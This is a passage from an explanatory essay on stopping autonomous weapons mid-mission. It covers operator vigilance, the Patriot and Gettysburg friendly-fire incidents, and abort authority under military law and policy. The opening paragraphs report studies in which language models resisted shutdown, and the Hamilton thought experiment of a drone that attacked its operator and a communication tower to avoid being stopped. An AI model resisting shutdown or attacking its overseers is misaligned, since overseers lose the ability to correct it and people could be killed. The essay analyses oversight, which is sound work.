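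Thorstad replies that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and that an agent may value doing as people ask. His dog, for example, would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told. This reply is good for an AI with broad goals but weaker for an aircraft whose objective covers only sites and fuel. Such an aircraft would, however, have far fewer ways to resist.

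Thorstad also warns that some remedies make systems less useful. One training method, based on Thornley's work, produces agents with no preference between long and short periods of operation. An aircraft trained this way might be as likely to choose a short mission as a full one, even if the short mission left many sites unsearched.

Thorstad reviews studies in which some leading language models resisted shutdown in some situations, and clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

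The best-known military example is a simulation that never took place. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. In the story, as PolitiFact recounts it, a drone had the task of destroying missile sites, but a human gave the final order. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was preferable, so it attacked the operator who refused permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

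On 2 June 2023, the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He still called the outcome plausible. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

The story is therefore not evidence of how a real drone would behave, but it illustrates an objection to penalties that Soares and colleagues had raised. Penalising one way of blocking an order leaves the incentive to block it, so a capable system will look for another way. Hamilton's imaginary drone could also have carried out its two attacks only if it was allowed to fire at people and towers. A check outside the planner that allowed fire only at the coordinates of approved missile sites would have blocked both.

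## Whether operators notice and decide in time

An abort switch beyond the planner's control still needs a person to use it. In the earlier example of a munition approaching its target, the operator had eight seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and decide whether to abort. An alert operator who expects trouble might manage that. But the operator of the 40-site aircraft may have spent two hours looking at desert while the aircraft made almost no mistakes. If the monitor misses the fault, there will be no alarm.

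The operator needs what psychologists call situational awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses the standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending the situation and projecting what will happen next. An operator who sees the aircraft turn towards a lorry has reached only the first level. To abort in time, the operator must also understand that the aircraft has mistaken the lorry for a radar vehicle and foresee that it will attack within seconds.

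### Attention on a quiet watch

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research since 1948, when psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for brief, occasional signals. Mackworth found that people missed more signals after the first half hour. Urging them to pay attention had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline.

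Researchers still dispute the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, want stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking at the screen. The remedy depends on the cause, because a rule about when to abort could help an operator who hesitates but not one who is looking elsewhere.

Rare signals are also harder to detect. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the share of displays containing a signal ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. People detected a larger share of the signals when they were more common, but also raised more false alarms. A dangerous fault in a military aircraft should be much rarer than 2 per cent.

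*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that researchers have found declines in vigilance among drivers of automated cars and in military monitoring, similar to those found in laboratories. It cites these findings against the objection of some psychologists that laboratories create the decline by giving people an artificial and tedious task. According to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, trained lifeguards become noticeably worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, whatever their experience.

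Even short waits slow people's reactions. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. They had to spot three-second changes in speed, altitude, heading or flap position and judge whether the autopilot had followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart. The longer the volunteers had waited, the more slowly they reacted, and in about 10 per cent of cases they did not respond at all. Twelve people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but their longest wait was only about a minute and a half, whereas the 40-site aircraft's search lasts two hours.

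This slow return to an active role is part of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but that operators then detect failures later and need time to work out what the system is doing before they can intervene.

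### Advice that is right three times out of four

An attentive operator can still trust the system too much. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one and was correct 75 per cent of the time. The students knew it was only "reasonably reliable", had up to 25 seconds to decide, and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

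For half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. These are the results for students who saw no confidence rating:

| | Basic display | Display that explained the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 15% | 9% |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

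The students accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice even though the errors were visible on the explanatory display. The explanations made them more willing to accept good advice but hardly better at catching mistakes. For an abort, this means operators would make fewer unnecessary stops but miss about as many failures.

With the basic display, the students made the right choice in about 82 per cent of missions. In 20 practice missions without advice, the same group had scored 84 per cent. Practice and test are not strictly comparable, but the advice seems to have made the students faster without making them more accurate.

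### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to confuse one object with another.

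Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but that this changed after Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. He warned against relying on the mode in 1992, but the Army did not act on it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its descent matched the Patriot system's profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The profile was very broad because it covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

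The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, possibly without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

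The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a unit that had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

The crew noticed the symbol, made the check available to them and acted in time, so inattention does not explain this mistake. They had no independent evidence that the system was wrong, and the Ministry of Defence found that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It also concluded that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The same delay could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

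Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

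Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and locked onto White's aircraft instead.

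The accounts agree that the crews believed they faced a missile, but differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the order was only to prepare, but it had the effect of an order to attack because of the precaution meant to give people time to think.

A Patriot operator can also abort a missile in flight. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Washington Post reports that Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

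The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage. But the board found that IFF had performed very poorly, that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would have to in a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

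At that ratio, even a very accurate system produces many false targets. If Patriot had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because "an inadequately trained crew" makes an automated system "de facto" fully automatic. He credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong, adding checks before firing, and teaching crews to question its classifications. But when he wrote in 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests that did not follow the script.

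### Five minutes without an order

On 21 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit its target after the crew had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind the second aircraft.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The data network linking ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been unreliable for weeks. People on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. At 11:25 p.m., a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". For almost five minutes, the officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement.

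The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes came too late to stop either. The investigation does not attribute the incident to an automatic mode, so it is better evidence about people than about autonomy. The staff heard a pilot's voice, a clearer sign of trouble than a line on a chart, and still took minutes to act.

### Stopping a system that was right

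Commanders can also overcorrect. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistaken shot, but largely by taking Patriot out of action. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

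Individual operators make the same error on a smaller scale. With the better display, the students in the vehicle experiment rejected 9 per cent of the correct advice. An operator with that error rate would wrongly stop about one in ten correct attacks, which might leave a radar intact in a desert or, during a missile raid, could let a missile hit a city.

Frequent false alarms make it harder for operators to respond well. If one run in ten failed, the robot monitor described earlier would produce about 32 false alarms for every 9 correct ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 78 per cent of the time but would miss every failure. Richard and colleagues note that trust depends on a system's recent successes and failures and can stop matching how well the system performs. After five false alarms in a morning, an operator may therefore assume the sixth is false too, even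 if the monitor is as accurate as ever.

People can overreact to a warning too. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on ice forming on aircraft, in which software showed pilots a confidence rating for its advice. The pilots became less likely to follow bad advice, but many began rejecting all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

### One person and many drones

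Armed forces want one operator to supervise many aircraft, which leaves less attention for each. Suppose each drone raises an alarm every ten minutes on average, and the operator spends 30 seconds on each alarm. Ten drones would keep the operator busy half the time, so about half of new alarms would arrive while the operator was handling another. In the earlier example, the whole chain of actions had only three seconds to spare, so most alarms that had to wait would be handled too late. With two drones, about one alarm in ten would arrive while the operator was busy.

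*GURU* (2026) reports that US civil rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In DARPA field trials, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. The trials show that one person can direct a very large group, but noticing when one member goes wrong is harder.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether people notice a change. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour.

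Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next, but when the number rose by eight, accuracy fell below that of people who had just watched a group of the same size. Even after a small decrease in the number of drones, people felt busier than those whose group had stayed the same size, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over.

This suggests that an operator who takes over a colleague's drones should receive a few at a time. The experiment does not establish a safe maximum, and Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because it would depend on the task, the display and the drones' behaviour. They also point out that software could detect missing drones, leaving people to deal with unfamiliar problems. Such problems take longer, so a limit based on spotting missing drones would probably be too high.

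### Displays, alarms and breaks

The TNO framework implies a display that compares actual performance with the forecast the commander approved. The vehicle experiment used a display that explained individual recommendations, so its results apply only indirectly. Mackworth's finding about feedback is some reason to expect a comparison display to help, since a running comparison gives the operator something to check between alarms.

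In a similar experiment with uncrewed vehicles, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that extra information improved decisions only when the display also recommended a choice. A performance chart might therefore work better with an explicit recommendation to abort or continue, although operators could also come to trust that recommendation too much.

Stating the software's confidence helped less than one might expect. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate:

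| Label | Incorrect recommendations per 100 missions | Share of them accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 20 | 26% |
| Highly confident | 5 | 36% |

The students were more suspicious of the less confident advice but accepted more of the mistakes in the confident advice. Overall, they accepted about 7 of the 25 incorrect recommendations (28 per cent), the same share as students who used the basic display without labels.

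Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people made better decisions with a graded alarm, which had an intermediate level such as "potentially too high", than with one that showed only "OK" or "too high". Other experiments with graded advice found no benefit, so an air force would need to test its own alarm before relying on it.

Breaks take fewer resources and have more evidence behind them. In one early study that Klein and Feltmate review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and slow reactions. Half-hour shifts would divide the 40-site aircraft's four-hour flight into eight watches. But each new operator would need time to understand the situation, so a handover should not happen during an attack.

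### Practising with planted faults

A crew that has never seen the system fail has little chance to learn what failure looks like. Hawley criticises the Army for training Patriot crews in "rote drills" before 2003 and argues that crews need difficult cases that force them to question the system. An instructor could create such a case by planting a fault, such as a two-kilometre shift in the simulated aircraft's position, and checking whether the crew notices that the photographs do not match the sites.

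*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a similar method in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the automation silently failed and steered towards a motorcycle. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that drivers could not learn where to look, but they also warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions. Drivers who expect a failure in each trial will probably do better than an operator who has seen none in a year.

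A good drill also tests understanding, because a pilot who presses abort at the right time but gives the wrong reason may have been lucky. In *FleetScape* (2026), drone pilots supervised groups of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The researchers paused the simulation at set moments, including during a satellite-navigation error, and asked the pilots why the automation had stopped for particular drones.

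Planting faults during real watches would also make signals more frequent, which should raise detection, but the evidence on signal frequency suggests it would raise false alarms too. An operator might dismiss a real fault as a drill. The console would have to show that a fault was planted as soon as the operator responded, and block the resulting order before it reached a real aircraft.

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, yet crews still struggled when tests departed from the script. Drills probably work best for faults similar to those practiced.

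### When approval becomes automatic

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined how militaries test AI agents for command and control, which plan, assign tasks and use other programs with little direction. In one of their scenarios, a system continually reassigns military units while officers approve its recommendations. The system determines how much the officers must review, so they have the least time for each decision when the fighting is fastest.

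Approval rates can rise because the system has improved or because officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues argue that once officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They want armed forces to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to record why.

The rejection rate alone can't separate a good system from a careless operator. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two operators each reject 10:

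| | Operator who checks | Operator who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 of 10 | Usually none |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 2 | Usually 10 |
| Planted faults caught, out of 50 | About 40 | 0 or 1 |

Two operators can each approve 99 per cent of a system's proposals even though only one of them provides any protection. To tell them apart, someone has to establish which of their rejections were correct. This is much easier when instructors plant the faults, because they already know which proposals should be rejected.

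Records should also include recommendations that the operator ignored. The simulation in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* logs whether a person accepts, rejects or ignores each suggestion for guiding aircraft past enemy fire. In a weapon's automatic mode, ignoring a target has the same effect as approving it. Eye tracking could help identify neglect, since Ficarella and colleagues predicted reaction times from eye movements better than chance.

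Richard and colleagues do not test whether these measures improve supervision. They leave that to future research because it requires experiments on people.

### Supervision at machine speed

ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in a 2026 policy paper that human supervision fails in realistic combat when the operator's only role is to step in and stop an attack. It said that faster decisions and excessive trust in the system lead operators to let attacks proceed without real scrutiny. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences.

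Five seconds would rule out the most hopeless cases but is still a short time. The students choosing between two vehicles took more than ten seconds on average to reach a correct decision, even though they were trained and not under fire. The exemption would probably also cover Patriot, whose crew had about a minute in the Tornado case and still made the wrong decision.

Hawley is nearly as pessimistic. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, particularly if they must stay vigilant for long periods. But he also points to organisations that manage dangerous and unpredictable work well, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, where people stay wary of small errors. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that oversight can work if operators understand the system, have the authority and time to intervene, and do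 not have too much to watch.

The Tornado case supports this more hopeful view in one respect. The British inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Working IFF would have prevented the attack. Fixing these failures of equipment and preparation would have let the crew make much better use of the minute they had.

No display or training can give an operator enough time to abort the fast munition described earlier, which hits its target 3.3 seconds after the first detectable sign of trouble. Supervision of the 40-site aircraft could be a real safeguard against an engine that loses oil over an hour, but exist in name only during the last moments of an attack. Hawley accepts that people must give the system more freedom against a raid of many ballistic missiles, because they could not keep up with each shot. The operator's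 most important decisions are then when to switch on the automatic mode and when to switch it off once friendly aircraft enter the area.

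## Who may abort, who must, and who answers for it

An operator who spots a fault in time may still hesitate because they are unsure whether they have the authority to stop the attack, or because they fear having to defend the decision afterwards. Rules about authority and blame can therefore delay an abort as much as a poor display can.

### Who may call a halt

Some military doctrines make it much easier to stop an attack than to start one. In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly troops. The US joint doctrine publication *Close Air Support* (JP 3-09.3) requires a trained controller to clear these attacks, but lets either the controller or the aircrew abort them. In one form of control, the controller clears several attacks at once within set limits and keeps the authority to abort them. A commander does something similar when approving a plan for the 40-site aircraft.

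Anyone on a firing range who sees something dangerous is expected to call "cease fire", whatever their rank. On missile test ranges, however, only the safety officer controls the destruct command, because using it by mistake destroys a working missile.

The TNO framework falls between these, since it says either the commander or an operator can abort and mentions no one else. A wider rule might have let the staff lawyer on the *Gettysburg* order "hold fire" directly on noticing the friendly tracks, although the ship had probably fired both missiles by then.

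An invented example shows what wider authority costs. Suppose five people watch 1,000 attacks, 10 of which are mistakes. Each person recognises a mistaken attack in time 60 per cent of the time, and wrongly calls for an abort in 2 per cent of sound attacks. If their judgements are independent, the results are:

| Who can stop an attack | Mistaken attacks stopped | Sound attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
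| One designated person | 6 of 10 | 20 of 990 |
| Any one of the five | 9.9 of 10 | 95 of 990 |
| Any two who agree | 9.1 of 10 | 4 of 990 |

Letting anyone abort stops about four more mistaken attacks than relying on one person, but also cancels 75 more sound ones. That is worthwhile if one mistaken attack does more harm than cancelling about 19 sound ones. Requiring two people to agree seems best in theory, but agreement takes time, and even the slow munition in the earlier example left only three seconds to spare.

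The gain also depends on the five people having different information. If they all watch the same display and it mislabels a lorry as a radar vehicle, they will tend to make the same mistake.

Who should be allowed to order an abort probably depends on what the order does. An aircraft that holds fire can usually attack again a few minutes later, so many people could safely have that power. Recalling the aircraft gives up the rest of the mission, and destroying it is irreversible, so there is a better case for limiting who can give those orders. Missile defence is an exception, because holding fire for a few seconds may let a missile through.

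### Answering for an abort

In the TNO framework, a person who orders an abort can face legal consequences. Elands and colleagues write that anyone who intervenes against plans or actions the machine derived from its goal function will be held accountable for disregarding the limits set by lawmakers or military authorities. That person may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities.

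The reasoning is partly democratic. Lawmakers and military authorities have already decided, without time pressure, how to weigh the mission against harm to civilians. An operator who overrides the result replaces that judgement with a personal one. Elands and colleagues also want to relieve commanders of moral pressure that could make them over-cautious and their actions less effective.

The rule is also meant to make responsibility easier to trace. Elands and colleagues describe a "many hands problem" in current operations, where so many people and programs contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible. In their framework, lawmakers and the commander answer for the goals they set, and the manufacturer answers for testing the system before deployment. If something goes wrong, a court uses evidence and explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system to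 decide who is accountable.

However, it is unclear which aborts the rule covers. If a broken part makes the aircraft attack outside its area, the attack does not comply with the goal function, so stopping it should not count as disregarding anyone's limits. A shortfall in results is harder to classify, since the aircraft may be following its goal function perfectly and falling short because of decoys. The framework allows the commander to abort in that case, but the abort would still go against a plan derived from the function.

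The operator often cannot tell which case applies. An aircraft that turns towards a lorry may have a faulty camera, or it may have a goal function that gives too little weight to lorry drivers' lives. An operator who aborts is correcting a malfunction if the camera is at fault, but overruling the legislature if the goal function is. The operator has a few seconds to decide and may not learn which it was until months later.

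Blame also falls unevenly. An operator who lets the attack continue has followed a plan that the commander approved and a function that lawmakers helped to write, so any blame is shared. An operator who aborts stands alone. Let *a* be the personal cost of a wrong abort, *b* the personal cost of wrongly letting an attack continue, and *p* the probability that the system is misbehaving. An operator who wanted only to avoid blame would abort when

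$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a wrong abort hurts the operator four times as much as a wrong decision to continue, they will wait until they are 80 per cent sure that aborting is right. By the earlier calculations, they should abort at about 5 per cent if the system could do great harm to others. Their own interests would favour aborting that early only if a wrong abort hurt them no more than a nineteenth as much as a wrong decision to continue. Operators rarely make this calculation in an emergency, but they know which decision will get them into trouble.

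A rule that protects aborts made in good faith would reduce *a*. Operators would face no penalty if they honestly believed, on the information they had, that there were grounds to abort, but they would still have to report what they saw. US civil aviation has a similar rule. A pilot may break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, and must send a written report if the authorities ask for one. The pilot may also have to explain the decision, but the rule starts by granting permission, whereas the TNO wording starts from the assumption that the person has disregarded a limit.

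The law of war already gives people who use force some protection of this kind. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of a charge over the devastation of northern Norway. He had ordered it because he expected a Soviet advance that never came, and the tribunal judged the order by the facts as they appeared to him at the time. It would be odd to judge a person who stops an attack more strictly than one who orders it.

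Protection alone may not change behaviour much, because fear of punishment is evidently not the only thing that keeps people committed to a plan. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of the unstable approaches that airline policies require them to abandon.

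There are also good reasons to keep some accountability for aborting. An operator might abort out of panic or opposition to the mission, and stopping a missile defence system could kill the people it protects. A fairer version of the TNO rule would also require operators to explain why they let an attack continue after a monitor raised an alarm. The Army board applied this kind of accountability when it recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer for not aborting a missile.

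Any review also needs evidence from outside the system. Suppose an operator recalls the 40-site aircraft because its navigation has drifted and it is photographing empty desert. The aircraft's log records every site as a success, so a court relying on it would conclude that the operator had recalled an aircraft that was working perfectly.

TNO's later position paper, from 2023, makes the original rule harder to defend because it requires the operator to take over when the goal function does not cover the situation. An operator who has a duty to intervene in such situations should not be presumed to have done wrong by intervening.

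### When the law requires a stop

Article 57(2)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes some aborts a legal duty. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

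The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty as part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The duty to abort covers far fewer cases than the commander's authority to do so. It does not require anyone to recall an aircraft because it has handled only 13 of 20 sites correctly, or because its engine is failing over empty desert. But if the aircraft is attacking a civilian lorry, the duty requires aborting the attack, however valuable the rest of the mission is. Commanders weigh military value against civilian harm only when the target is military and they must judge whether the expected harm to civilians nearby would be excessive.

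"Suspend" is useful here because it allows for doubt. An operator who thinks a vehicle might be a lorry can hold fire and look again without ending the mission.

Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack. Its paragraph on precautions before an attack applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel has no such limit. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, that duty applies above all to the people who carry out the attack. For an operator-supervised system, that would include the operator. An operator who saw the lorry and waited for the commander's permission to cancel could therefore be in breach of the law, even if local rules reserved that decision for the commander.

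This also limits the TNO rule. If the law requires an abort, the operator needs no other justification for it. The framework is meant to avoid such conflicts by building the laws of war into the goal function, but a badly weighted function could still favour an unlawful attack.

The difficult case is a system that nobody can contact, such as the Russian drone that apparently had no antennas when it struck Zaporizhzhia. If its camera records a bus beside the target, the bus has not become apparent to any person. One possible reading is that the duty to abort then has no effect, as with artillery shells, which are lawful even though nobody can recall them.

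The comparison with shells is weak, however, because a shell lands before much can change. The longer a weapon flies without a link, the more its users depend on information that nobody can correct. Suppose civilians turn up near a given target about once every ten hours. The chance that they arrive during a shell's 40-second flight is about 1 in 900. If the 40-site aircraft attacks its last site three hours after take-off, the chance that they have arrived by then is 26 per cent.

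Under a better reading, commanders must act before launch. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If a weapon with a working link is available and would achieve the same result, commanders should need a good reason to send one without it. If no link is possible, they can shorten the mission. In the example, if attacks were limited to the first half hour after launch, the chance that civilians had arrived would fall to about 5 per cent. Commanders can also restrict the area, or program the system to suspend an attack when it detects people.

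Such a program leaves the legal duty with the people who plan and launch the attack, not with the weapon, and they remain responsible for whether the program is good enough. They should not be able to escape the duty by ignoring the video, since Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians.

The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons calls for more explicit rules that would limit targets, duration, area and scale, and require human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Existing law does not clearly require every weapon to allow such supervision.

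### What the Pentagon requires

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a system that cannot finish an attack within its limits either to end the attack or to ask an operator. A system without a link to an operator can therefore comply by ending the attack itself.

The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand. They must give clear feedback on the system's status, show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These features are useful for an abort, but the rules don't require the comparison between actual and predicted results on which the TNO framework depends. A display could therefore show a healthy engine, a good link and eight weapons remaining without showing that the aircraft was mishandling every site.

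The directive's use of the word "monitoring" could also mislead. Before the military fields a system, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the environment, in the system's input data and in how people use it. The purpose is to find out when the system needs more testing. This monitoring might reveal over several months that an enemy had repainted its vehicles, but the directive does not present it as a way to notice a camera icing over mid-flight.

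The officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This, too, mainly protects later missions.

The nearest thing to a general requirement for an abort is the principle that AI should be "governable". Under this principle, the department will design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and will be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. A strict reading would rule out an AI weapon that nobody could stop after launch. But the principle does not specify who must stop the weapon or how quickly, so an onboard timer or automatic rule might be enough. It also applies only to AI, and the directive as a whole excludes mines, so the principle would not cover a weapon like CAPTOR.

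Other parts of the directive support the looser reading. It defines operator-supervised systems as one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that others exist. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive makes weapons that operators cannot stop harder to approve, but does not ban them. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they attack only equipment and defend bases, crewed platforms or certain deployed uncrewed vehicles. A ship-defence gun with an operator who can stop it is therefore easier to approve than a hunting drone without one. The deputy secretary of defense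 can waive the review for urgent military need.

The three sets of rules lead to different answers in the same situations:

| Situation | TNO framework | Article 57 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results far below the forecast, no danger to civilians | Commander or operator may abort | No duty | No specific duty |
| The system cannot finish an attack within its time or area | They may abort if this breaches the mission's goals or limits | A duty only if the target is protected or the harm would be excessive | The system must end the attack or get operator input |
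| The target turns out to be a civilian lorry | They may abort, but may have to justify it if the goal function allowed the attack | Attackers must cancel or suspend | Users must follow the law of war |

A written policy also does not ensure that projects follow it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo.

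Ten projects are a small share of the more than 300 the department is building, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. Staffing is more worrying. The office that helps teach these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The department agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address this, but had not done so by 22 October.

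### A new directive and a possible law

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether the department met that deadline. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, so any new text may soon change.

The order does limit what an update can say. The new directive must be consistent with the memorandum's policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition is closer to the TNO framework than the 2023 directive is, because it mentions outcomes. Under it, an aircraft that kept missing radar vehicles would be a problem even if its engine worked perfectly.

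But the definition sets no time limit, so correcting the software a week after the aircraft has destroyed a lorry would arguably count as corrective action. To protect anyone during a mission, the new directive must require that an operator or the system be able to act before the harm occurs.

The same policy also calls for faster adoption and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warned of the risks of a revision that shortened testing, weakened safeguards or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. In the accompanying letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance speed against the danger of an enemy manipulating weapons into attacking friendly forces or civilians. An abort is one of the few protections left once such manipulation succeeds.

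In a January speech quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The memorandum leaves accountability with commanders and the heads of agencies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, contrast this with oversight by external regulators. Keeping responsibility in the chain of command fits the law of war and avoids the confusion of asking an outside body to intervene in a mission. But it also means the organisation that wants the mission to succeed reviews its own decisions to continue it.

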